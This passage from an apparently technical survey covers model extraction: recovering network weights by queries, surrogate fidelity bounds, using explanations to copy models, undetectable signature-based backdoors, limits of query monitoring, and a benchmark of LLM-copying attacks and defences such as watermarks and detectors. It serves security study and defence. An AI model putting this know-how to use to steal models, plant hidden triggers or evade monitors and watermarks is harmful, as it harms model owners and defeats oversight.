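3. Keep the ratios that turn up at more than one kink. Two kinks from the same first-layer unit give the same answer, while kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent ones.
4. Determine the signs, calculate the first layer's outputs for any input, and repeat the process on the next layer.

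The attack used about 3 million queries and took under an hour to recover a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. That network had a single hidden layer, and the deeper networks the attack recovered had at most about 4,000 parameters. The attacker had to know the architecture, submit arbitrary inputs and receive full numerical outputs at high precision. In general, the computation needed to find the signs also grew exponentially.

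Researchers have since relaxed several of these conditions. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that a 2024 paper removed the exponential step for attackers who see numerical outputs, and that a 2026 paper carried out the whole attack on trained networks. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first method that in theory produces an equivalent network from class labels alone. The number of queries was polynomial, meaning it grew no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, but the running time was exponential. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) made the running time polynomial too. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then found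 an exception for units that are almost always on. Such units rarely produce a kink, and catching them switching gets exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposes recovering their weights from the next layer instead.

Ito and colleagues combined these ideas to extract trained networks using only labels. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, or about 14,000 parameters. The copies matched the targets' outputs on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The attack took about 5 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer one. At a thousand queries a second, that would take two months for a four-layer network and more than three years for a six-layer one, so this attack poses little threat for now to a lender that returns only decisions. The query count could still fall. Almost all the queries are used to collect points where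 a kink meets a decision boundary, and Ito and colleagues name this as the step to improve.

Related work addresses the other conditions. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives another way to find the signs from labels, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers image networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

Defences have done badly so far. Rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences that the original attack measures, but an attacker can take larger steps. A defence called TraintoDefend trains units to have similar weights, which makes their kinks hard to tell apart. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only the attack's rule for deciding which measurements belong to the same unit. With numerical outputs, recovery of the protected layer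 rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested.

Even a perfect attack can recover only one of many networks that behave identically. Jagielski and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights going into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing those coming out by the same number changes nothing that a query could detect. In practice, matching predictions show even less about the weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) ran a reconstruction with privileged access to the target's internals. When they withheld the target's weights from the step that finds the signs, the signs became less accurate, yet the finished copy still agreed closely with the target.

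### What agreement on test inputs guarantees

Most testers will have a trained surrogate and a set of inputs on which they compared it with the target. Suppose the two agreed on all $n$ test inputs, drawn independently from a distribution $D$. If the true rate of disagreement on $D$ were $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the guarantee. With confidence $1-\delta$, the rate of disagreement is below

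$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If a surrogate agrees with the deployed model on all 3,000 test inputs, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. One disagreement would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the tester used the same inputs to choose the best of 20 surrogates, the allowed error probability, $\delta = 0.05$, has to be split across all 20, and the bound for perfect agreement becomes $\ln(20/0.05)/3{,}000$, or 0.2%.

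The guarantee holds for any model and requires no knowledge of how the target works. But it only limits the total disagreement on $D$, which could all be within one group of applicants. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, total disagreement of 0.1% means the surrogate could be wrong about up to 1% of the group. If the group makes up one applicant in 2,000, the surrogate could be wrong about every member.

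The insider's override in the earlier example affected 10 of 10,000 applications, or 0.1%. A surrogate that matched the lender's decisions on all other applications would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a 3,000-input test.

The bound does not apply to inputs that never occur under $D$. This matters because an attack usually changes an input, and an altered application may be unlike any real one. A tester can get a relevant guarantee by altering applications as the attacker would and comparing the surrogate and target on those. The same formula applies, with $D$ as the distribution of altered applications.

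### The same decisions for different reasons

Two models can also agree on every ordinary input while relying on different features. Suppose the lender's records contain two income figures, one stated by the applicant and one from a payroll service, and the two are equal in every row of the log. The lender's model approves anyone whose payroll income is at least 30,000 and ignores the stated figure. A surrogate trained on the log might instead apply the same threshold to the stated figure.

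The surrogate's fidelity on the log is 100%, and a million more rows of the same kind wouldn't change that. But SHAP would attribute the surrogate's predictions entirely to stated income, and the target's not at all. The surrogate would always approve an applicant who earned 20,000 but claimed to earn 50,000, while the target would always reject them.

No analysis of the log can tell the two rules apart, because the log contains no case in which they differ. The tester has to create one. Two chosen queries distinguish four rules that all fit the log perfectly:

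| Rule for approval | Stated 50,000, payroll 20,000 | Stated 20,000, payroll 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll income at least 30,000 | decline | approve |
| Stated income at least 30,000 | approve | decline |
| Both at least 30,000 | decline | decline |
| Either at least 30,000 | approve | approve |

A rule based on the average of the two incomes would give the same answers as the last row, but a third query could separate them. With a stated income of 35,000 and a payroll income of 20,000, the average is too low.

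This test requires control over both the stated income and the figure from the payroll service. An outsider can't change what the payroll service reports, but can still learn whether lying about stated income works, which may be all they want to know. The owner can feed any pair of values directly to the model. An auditor who has only logs can't set either figure, and should report that the decisions depend on income without saying which figure the model uses.

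Features in real data are rarely exactly equal, but a near match causes almost the same problem. If the two incomes differ in one row in a thousand, choosing the wrong one lowers the surrogate's fidelity by at most 0.1 percentage points. Experiments are needed to find out how often surrogates make this mistake.

### Rules that queries are unlikely to find

The recovery attacks depend on finding every part of the target that affects its output. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this can be infeasible in the worst case by constructing small networks whose output is zero almost everywhere. If each input feature can take $p$ values, a network of width $3k$ can have a nonzero output on as little as a fraction $p^{-k}$ of all inputs. Finding that region can take about $p^k$ queries, even with full numerical outputs. With four fields of 100 possible values each, an override for a single combination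 would affect one input in 100 million.

Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two networks always give the same output is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also cite earlier work on learning deep networks with random weights. It shows that methods that use data only through noisy averages, as gradient descent does, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth.

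These results concern worst cases or random networks, and training doesn't usually produce a network designed to hide something, so they don't contradict the successful attacks. But the attacks can miss the same kind of hidden behavior. Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. A unit that comes on only for an insider's strange combination of values would fall in that group.

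For most real models, theory can't yet predict how many queries it takes to make a close copy, such as a copy of a particular credit model to within 1%. Zhao and colleagues say in their survey that current frameworks are insufficient for quantifying the limits of extraction. An owner therefore has to find out by trying to copy the model.

### Backdoors that no tester can find by querying

Someone who trains a model can hide a rule much more thoroughly than an insider who picks a strange combination. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company adds a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants.

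One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid one. The backdoored model treats the least significant digits of an application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key's holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is infeasible for any efficient tester who can only send queries, assuming the signature scheme is secure. Even a tester who obtains some of these inputs can't make a new one. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most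 of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

A surrogate of the backdoored model would in effect be a surrogate of the clean one. It could reach 100% fidelity on every input the tester tried, and no explanation tool would show the backdoor. The exercise would still correctly show what a stranger could learn, because a stranger can't find the backdoor either, but it would not show that the model is safe from whoever trained it.

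The signature construction hides the backdoor only from testers who don't look inside the model. For certain simpler training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient tester can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. These rely on stronger cryptographic assumptions and on the trainer tampering with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* goes further, describing backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

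*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on those examples teaches the model the hidden rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The proof assumes that the defender can see the model's weights and already has examples that trigger the backdoor, whereas someone who can only send queries may never find one.

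The bank can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which would spoil a signature hidden in small details. Rounding the requested amount to the nearest thousand might have the same effect. This defence works only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are, and a trainer who expects the noise can make them larger. A few more rounds of training won't reliably help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive them.

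### Limits on catching an extractor

Hall's list of defences included watching for suspicious queries. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studies defences that judge customers by the pattern of their queries. Such a defence should let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone trying to copy it. Karchmer proves that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, under the standard assumption that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard.

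The proof uses an attack whose queries no efficient observer can distinguish from an honest customer's. The attacker generates the queries using secret information, which also lets the attacker learn more from the answers than the observer could. Monitoring can still easily catch someone who sends 10,000 near-identical applications in an hour, and many attackers may be no more careful than that. But Karchmer's result means that an owner shouldn't treat a log without suspicious queries as proof that nobody has copied the model. A cap on queries limits even covert attackers, though it limits honest customers equally.

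### When secrecy hurts the owner

Contrary to the assumption so far, the owner does not always benefit when outsiders know less. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows this for settings where people adapt to the rule that judges them. In the paper's model, people can change their features at a cost. If they don't know the rule, they learn an approximation from examples, such as the decisions their friends received, and adapt to that. The price of opacity is the owner's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

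Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and wants to approve those whose natural score is at least 50. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points through cosmetic changes, such as moving debt between accounts, and larger increases aren't worth the trouble, so the lender sets the cutoff at 60. If the cutoff is public, everyone with a natural score from 50 to 60 raises it to 60 and gets approved. Nobody below 50 can reach the cutoff, so the lender makes no mistakes.

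Now suppose the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 57. Those between 50 and 57 raise their scores to 57 and stop. Those between 57 and 60 think they have already passed and do nothing. The lender turns them all down, though it wanted to approve them. If applicants instead believe the bar is 63, those between 53 and 60 raise their scores to 63 and get approved, but those between 50 and 53 don't think it worth trying and get turned down. In both cases the lender loses good customers without keeping out any bad ones it would otherwise have approved.

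Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which the price of opacity is positive, and a simple count shows why such a condition exists. Let $E$ be the group of applicants who get a different decision when the rule is secret. For each of them, exactly one of the two decisions is right. So

$$\text{price of opacity}=\Pr(E)-2\Pr(E\text{ and the public rule errs}).$$

Secrecy increases the lender's error whenever it changes the decision for a share of applicants that is more than twice the public rule's error rate. A lender whose public rule would be very accurate therefore has the most to lose from secrecy.

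Keeping the cutoff secret can help a lender that hasn't allowed for gaming. Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points. If the cutoff is 50 and public, everyone who starts between 40 and 50 raises their score and gets a loan they shouldn't have. If applicants wrongly believe the cutoff is 57, only those who start between 47 and 50 get such loans.

An attacker with a faithful surrogate knows the lender's cutoff score, whether or not the lender publishes it. An applicant whose natural score is 45 can use that knowledge to get the loan if the cutoff is 50, but not if it is 60, because raising the score that far still isn't worthwhile. The higher cutoff works only because raising a score takes money or effort, so it fails if applicants can lie about their card use. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help then either, because it would mislead honest applicants without affecting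 an attacker who has the surrogate.

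## Experiments on how closely a model can be copied, and at what cost

Theory gives the exact number of queries needed to copy only a few kinds of model. For the rest, researchers train their own target model, copy it through an interface and count the queries.

### The standard experiment

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses a typical design. The experimenters train the target on 60% of a data set, give the copier 20% to use as queries, and keep the last 20% to compare the copy with the target. The copier sees only the target's answers and trains a surrogate on them. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the surrogate reaches fidelity $t$ on held-out inputs within $q$ queries. A lender could set $q$ to its own query limit and look for the highest $t$ that any attack achieves.

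This design favors the copier, because the queries come from the same source as the target's training data. A copier with such good data may hardly need to query the target. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They queried it with all 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a public labeled collection, and the resulting surrogate had 96.2% fidelity on a lenient measure based on the five most likely classes. A model trained on ImageNet's own labels, without queries, scored 95.1%. The surrogate agreed with the target mostly because both had learned the same task. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a comparison to a model trained without queries.

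### Why accuracy and fidelity differ

If the target is right on a share $a$ of inputs and the surrogate on a share $b$, then

$$a+b-1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1-|a-b|.$$

A copy's accuracy doesn't determine how often it agrees with its target. Two models that are each right 90% of the time could agree on every input if they make the same mistakes, or on only 80% if they make mistakes on different inputs. Accuracy also depends on what the copy is for. According to *D-ADD* (2025), copies made for finding adversarial examples, which only need to follow the target's decision boundary, classify much less accurately than copies made to replace the target.

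Jagielski and colleagues measured how much disagreement remains between a copy and its target even when the copier has the target's exact training images. They used a network that classifies pictures of clothing. In some runs, the copy also started from the same random weights as the target and was trained on the images in the same order.

| Inputs used for the comparison | Fidelity, same random choices as the target | Fidelity, different random choices |
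|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Test images altered to fool the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even with the random choices fixed, small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic produced different models. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a copier who learns from the target's answers can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity on ordinary images in this setting. The limit depends on the task. On photographs of house numbers, which the target read correctly 97.4% of the time, their best surrogate reached 97.6% fidelity.

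The copy and the target disagree on about two in five random inputs, which an owner who tested only ordinary images would miss. Similarly, a surrogate decision tree can match its target on ordinary records and still lack whole branches that few records reach. Oksuz and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, therefore recommend also testing on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space whenever someone claims to have recovered a model's full behaviour.

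### Labels, probabilities and the choice of queries

An attacker who solves for the weights of a logistic regression needed about 50 times as many queries when the probabilities were hidden. An attacker who trains a surrogate seems to depend less on such detail. In the ImageNet experiment, the target returned either the probabilities of all 1,000 classes or only the top five. After about 130,000 queries, the larger of two surrogates had a fidelity of 86.4% with all the probabilities and 86.7% with five, so hiding the other 995 gave almost no protection. Jagielski and colleagues did not run this experiment with a target that returned only the name of the class.

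A copier can save far more queries by also training on inputs it never sends to the target. Jagielski and colleagues used a training method called MixMatch, which guesses labels for those inputs and learns from both the guesses and the target's answers. On the house numbers, it reached 96.4% fidelity with 250 queries, while ordinary training needed 4,000 queries to reach 94.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same query counts gave 88.8% with MixMatch and 87.4% with ordinary training. An owner who tested only ordinary training might set a query limit 16 times too high. In these experiments, however, the copier had all of the target's training images, without their labels. A former employee of the lender who stole a file of applications without the decisions would be in a similar position.

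Someone copying a model without real images has to generate them, which takes far more queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test on CIFAR-10 in which a method of this kind took 20 million queries to produce a surrogate with 81% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues reached 87% with ordinary training on 4,000 real images. The comparison is rough because the target models differed, but their differences are unlikely to explain a 5,000-fold gap.

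Between these extremes, the copier can use real images from a source other than the target's training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) queried image classifiers without knowing their training data, their internals or even what the output classes meant. They still got a good copy when they used random images from other sources, and when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image service for as little as $30. According to *D-ADD*, the attack is a strong baseline when the query images resemble the target's training data.

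The attack in *Knockoff Nets* assumes unlimited queries, a full set of probabilities with every answer, and a publicly available pretrained network as the starting point for the surrogate, according to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined it. The re-examination also found that a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's worked well if both had started from pretrained networks, as *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports. A pretrained network already recognises edges, textures and common objects, so the copier only has to learn how the target sorts them. Someone copying a lender's model of income and debts has no obvious equivalent to start from. Knowing the target's architecture raises fidelity but is not always necessary, according to work cited in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*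 (2024).

### How much explanations help the copier

Many services return an explanation with each prediction, and Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of attackers who used such explanations to copy models. They argue that the right baseline is the same attacker without the explanation. If $M$ is a measure of success such as fidelity, the explanation's contribution is

$$\Delta = M(\text{answers and explanations}) - M(\text{answers only}),$$

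with the attacker's method, background knowledge and query budget held fixed. Suppose a new attack reaches 93% fidelity with explanations, and an older attack reached 80% without them. If the new attack reaches 90% with its explanations removed, they contributed three points, and the better method contributed the other ten.

Gradients save the most queries. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, a copier needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy on a small network that reads handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. This is partly because each gradient supplies 784 numbers, one for each pixel. On two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and at a lower accuracy.

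Gradients also help a copier who has to invent the queries. The method that took 20 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 uses most of them to estimate gradients. When Miura and colleagues had the target return gradients as explanations, the copier reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million queries, and 92% with 20 million. They kept the architectures and training closely matched, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the gradients. Even 2.5 million queries is more than most services would let one customer send.

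Counterfactuals, which lie just across the decision boundary, also reduce the number of queries a copier needs. Aïvodji and colleagues reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries on Adult, a data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The copier knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the threshold, so a copy that always predicted the lower income would score around 75% or 80%. In a more informative comparison, a copier who had counterfactuals but knew nothing about the data could do better than one who knew the full distribution and had eight times as many labels.

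Later attacks use counterfactuals to recover some models exactly. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Khouna and colleagues did this for decision trees and random forests when the service returned the nearest possible counterfactual. In many settings, their attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack Tramèr and colleagues used to copy the German credit tree. With so few queries, someone copying the model could pass for a customer looking for advice.

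LIME and SHAP attributions are less direct evidence about the boundary, but an attacker can use them to choose the next queries. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used these attributions to copy simple models in four steps.

1. Send a record and receive the decision with its explanation.
2. Pick the features with the most weight, usually the top three.
3. Make new records by moving those features just past the thresholds in the LIME explanation. SHAP gives no thresholds, so the attacker has to choose how far to move them.
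4. Query the new records, repeat until the budget runs out, and train a surrogate on the answers.

With SHAP explanations and 1,000 queries, the Autolycus attack reached 93.7% fidelity in copying a decision tree trained on the Adult data set. The path-finding attack needed 18,323 queries for the same data set, about 18 times as many, but it made an exact copy, and the Autolycus attacker started with five real records from each class. Neither figure shows how much the explanations alone helped. The paper's other baseline, a copy trained on the starting records without any queries, already did well on a breast-cancer data set.

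In several experiments, explanations added little or nothing. On a mushroom data set, Autolycus with SHAP hardly improved on the copier who sent no queries, except when the target was a logistic regression. It failed on images, since the weight of a single pixel gives the attacker almost no information. Results also depended on how many features of each explanation the attacker followed. A copy of a logistic regression on the Adult data set reached at most 77% fidelity when the attacker followed only the top feature, but 95% when the attacker followed five.

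Processing a gradient can also make it less useful to a copier. Miura and colleagues tried two common methods that average gradients over many inputs. The averaged gradients helped on simpler images but worked less well on CIFAR-10. In a matched comparison by Yan and colleagues, however, explanations helped most on harder images, raising the surrogate's accuracy by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points on its 100-class version, compared with 1.3 and 1.5 points on two easy data sets. These results don't provide a reliable ranking of explanation tools by risk. The risk depends on whether the explanation contains something that the particular attack can use.

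Query counts can also be ambiguous. When a customer requests one LIME or SHAP explanation, the service may have to run its own model thousands of times to produce it. Oksuz and colleagues ask experimenters to state whether they are counting customer requests or model runs, and to plot fidelity against queries instead of reporting only the final result.

### Explanations the attacker makes

If a service stops returning explanations, attackers can still make their own. They can run LIME on the target's predictions, or train a first surrogate and explain that. Oksuz and colleagues call these attacker-derived explanations. They cite an image study, also by Yan and colleagues, in which such explanations gave attackers part of the advantage they had gained from the target's own explanations. The attack by Magara and colleagues, which did not use a service's LIME thresholds, is similar.

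An explanation computed from a model's predictions, such as LIME-style weights, contains no information about the model that the predictions lacked, but it helps an attacker choose better queries or learn more from the answers. A gradient or an exact counterfactual from the service gives the attacker facts that would otherwise take many queries to find. Switching off explanations therefore removes most of the attacker's benefit if the service was returning gradients or counterfactuals, and much less if it was returning LIME-style weights. In both cases, the attacker can still copy the model from its answers.

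### Explanations that reveal less

Switching explanations off may not be legal. In the United States, for example, people who are refused credit have a right to specific reasons. An owner might alter the explanations instead, but the experiments on this are discouraging. In the Autolycus experiments, adding random noise to the thresholds in LIME explanations made the attack stronger, because the noise led it to try a wider variety of records. The explanations would have become useless before there was enough noise to stop the attack. Yan and colleagues found that altering image explanations changed the accuracy of a copying attack by at most 0.65 points. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy, a formal method of adding noise, were more effective at reducing the surrogate's agreement with the target, bringing it closer to the level without counterfactuals, and they remained of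 some use to customers.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose explanations that are true but narrow. Their method applies to models that refuse anyone who satisfies at least one of a set of rules. Suppose a lender's model has the rule "refuse if income is below 5,000", and a 19-year-old with an income of 4,000 applies. If the lender returns this rule as the explanation, an attacker learns the decision for everyone below that income. The lender could instead return "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The model refuses everyone who fits this description, but the description covers far fewer people.

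The program looks for a few extra conditions, three in the main experiments, that together exclude as many people in the training data as possible from the explanation. Finding the best set can be slow, but repeatedly adding the condition that excludes the most remaining people excludes at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the number the best set would. If an earlier explanation fits a new applicant, the lender returns it again, so the attacker learns nothing more from that query's explanation.

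Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit data sets against a copier with 2,000 queries. On two of them, the surrogate usually made more errors than when the lender returned the bare rule, and sometimes about as many as when the lender returned no explanation. On the third, the difference was smaller. LIME explanations sometimes revealed slightly less after the first 1,000 queries, but they were often wrong. On the largest US data set, from the credit-scoring company FICO, 20% of the applicants whom the model would have approved matched a LIME explanation for a refusal.

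The narrow explanations can mislead applicants who want advice. The 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that waiting until 21 would help, but the model would still refuse. Zhong and colleagues defend the explanation by pointing out that the lender could split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for everyone older, without changing any decisions. The narrow explanation would then be a complete rule. This is logically correct, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't see the second rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest attaching a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal. At best, the method makes the model as hard to copy as it would be from decisions alone.

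### Copying a language model

A chatbot returns text, so a copier trains a smaller language model to write similar responses. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this under the same conditions. The target was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each surrogate started as a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The copier saw only text. The paper measured accuracy on six public tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge. In place of fidelity, it used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. On the paper's scale, identical responses score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

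Here too, surrogates with the same accuracy differed in fidelity. With 1,000 queries, SeqKD, which trains directly on the target's responses, reached 61.1% accuracy and a similarity to the target of 0.337. Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answer from each response, reached the same accuracy but a similarity of 0.073. More elaborate training did not reliably help. GAD, which trains the surrogate against a second model whose task is to distinguish the surrogate's responses from the target's, had the best score in mathematics but the lowest average accuracy, and its surrogate repeated itself heavily.

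Liu and colleagues also varied the budget for four of the attacks. In this table, SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the target's responses over its own. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates follow-up questions from the answers.

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Similarity, 100 queries | Similarity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
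| SODA | 60.9% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 56.3% | 0.337 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.350 |

A hundred times as many queries barely changed the accuracy of two surrogates and lowered that of the others. Each surrogate began as a capable chatbot from the same developer as the target and probably had most of these abilities before the copying started, so the result does not show that 100 queries are enough to steal a large language model. The benchmark gives no accuracy scores for the starting model, which are the baseline needed to measure how much the queries added. The rule that Oksuz and colleagues set for explanations would require that baseline here.

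One of the defence tests does include the starting model for comparison, and the result supports this doubt. For these tests, Liu and colleagues used two Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, one with 72 billion parameters as the target and one with 7 billion as the surrogate. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the surrogate gave the same answer as the target 27.8% of the time before any copying. After 1,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates did so about 25% of the time. Only QEDKS increased the match, to 46.7%.

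### Ten defences for language models

None of the ten defences in the benchmark worked well against every attack that Liu and colleagues tried. Three of the defences alter the target's responses to make them less useful for training a surrogate. The table shows how much each changed the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points, after 1,000 queries.

| Defence | Against SeqKD | Against SODA | Against QEDKS |
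|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Trace Rewriting, which has a language model rephrase each response before the customer sees it, was the only defense that lowered accuracy every time. Each drop was less than one point, and differences that small could be chance. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the altered responses are worse for honest customers, although Zhao and colleagues call the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its protection critical.

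Three more defences check batches of 50 queries for signs of copying. Two of them, MMD and SEAT, flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS, whose generated questions follow templates. But of the 20 batches from SeqKD, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. SeqKD's queries came mostly from real conversations with chatbots, so they looked like ordinary traffic. PRADA, the third defence, flagged at most one batch from either attack. MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but Liu and colleagues tested them on only four batches of innocent queries. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all innocent batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of those four.

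To detect copying after it has happened, a model's owner can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the model's responses and later look for it in a suspected copy. In these experiments, the watermarks mostly failed to carry over. One of the three, ADFP, gave no meaningful signal for any attack. GINSEW's signal was stronger in two of the marked copies than in unmarked ones, and weaker in the third. The Radioactivity test gave overwhelming evidence of a watermark in the QEDKS surrogate, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the evidence was just as strong when the surrogate had learned from responses without any watermark.

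The tenth defence, DuFFin, used the 508 multiple-choice questions to judge whether one model descends from another. It ranked a copy above an unrelated model in 2 of 12 comparisons, whereas random guessing would do so half the time. Alibaba's own 7-billion-parameter chatbot, which Liu and colleagues had included as an unrelated model, agreed most with the target, at 70.5%.

Liu and colleagues then had the copier try to remove the watermark by rewriting responses before training on them. With Radioactivity's watermark, translating the responses into French and back lowered the SeqKD surrogate's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its similarity to the target from 0.377 to 0.088. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by two points and roughly halved the similarity. But the test had found no convincing evidence of a watermark in that surrogate even before any rewriting (p = 0.31), so the experiment can't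 show whether rewriting would remove one.

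## Experiments on whether the surrogate's explanations hold for the target

A tester who uses a surrogate's explanations to understand the target assumes that both models rely on the same features. Matching answers don't guarantee this, as the lender with two identical income columns showed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for cases where models of similar quality make the same decision on the same input but rely on different features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites an example from real data, a cancer genetics study in which different types of classifier reached similar accuracy but ranked substantially different genes highest.

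Those classifiers were trained independently on the same data. A surrogate is trained on the target's outputs, which might make the reasons for its predictions more similar to the target's, but few experiments have measured how similar they are.

### Copies of two malware detectors

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes the most direct test, in which the researchers copied two neural networks that detect malicious files. Drebin+ classifies Android apps using thousands of features, such as the permissions they request, and Mimicus+ classifies PDF documents using 135. Each network has two hidden layers of 200 units.

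For each detector, they trained three surrogates on its predictions, with one, two and three hidden layers, and assumed an unlimited query budget. They explained all the networks with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a white-box tool that starts from a network's output and divides the score among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input features. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the ten features with the most relevance in networks $i$ and $j$, the overlap is

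$$\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{10}.$$

The top ten features in the surrogate's and the original's explanations overlapped by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. Two random lists of ten from 135 features would share fewer than one feature on average, so the surrogates' explanations were informative about the originals, though they still got three to five of the top ten features wrong. Warnecke and colleagues don't report the surrogates' fidelity, and they had no comparison network trained on the same files without the original's answers, so it is unclear how much of the overlap came from copying the original and how much from learning the same task.

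On Drebin+, the surrogates had an overlap of about 0.85 with each other, which was higher than their overlap with the original. If surrogates A and B share 8.5 of their top ten features on average, and A shares only 7 with the original, then on average at least 1.5 of the features A and B share are missing from the original's top ten. All three surrogates learned from the same answers to the same inputs, so they could easily share mistakes. A tester who trains several surrogates and trusts whatever they have in common will overestimate how well the explanations fit the target.

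Top-ten lists can also make two models look more different than they are. Two Mimicus+ features count the JavaScript elements in a document, and one network might rely on the first while another relies on the second. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* warns that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

### Unstable and empty explanations

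Some of the disagreement between two explanations can come from the explanation tool. LIME and SHAP work from randomly altered copies of an input, so two runs on the same input and model can give different results. Warnecke and colleagues ran each tool three times and measured the overlap between the runs. They also included DAMD, which detects Android malware from raw program instructions, and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

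| Tool | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| LRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

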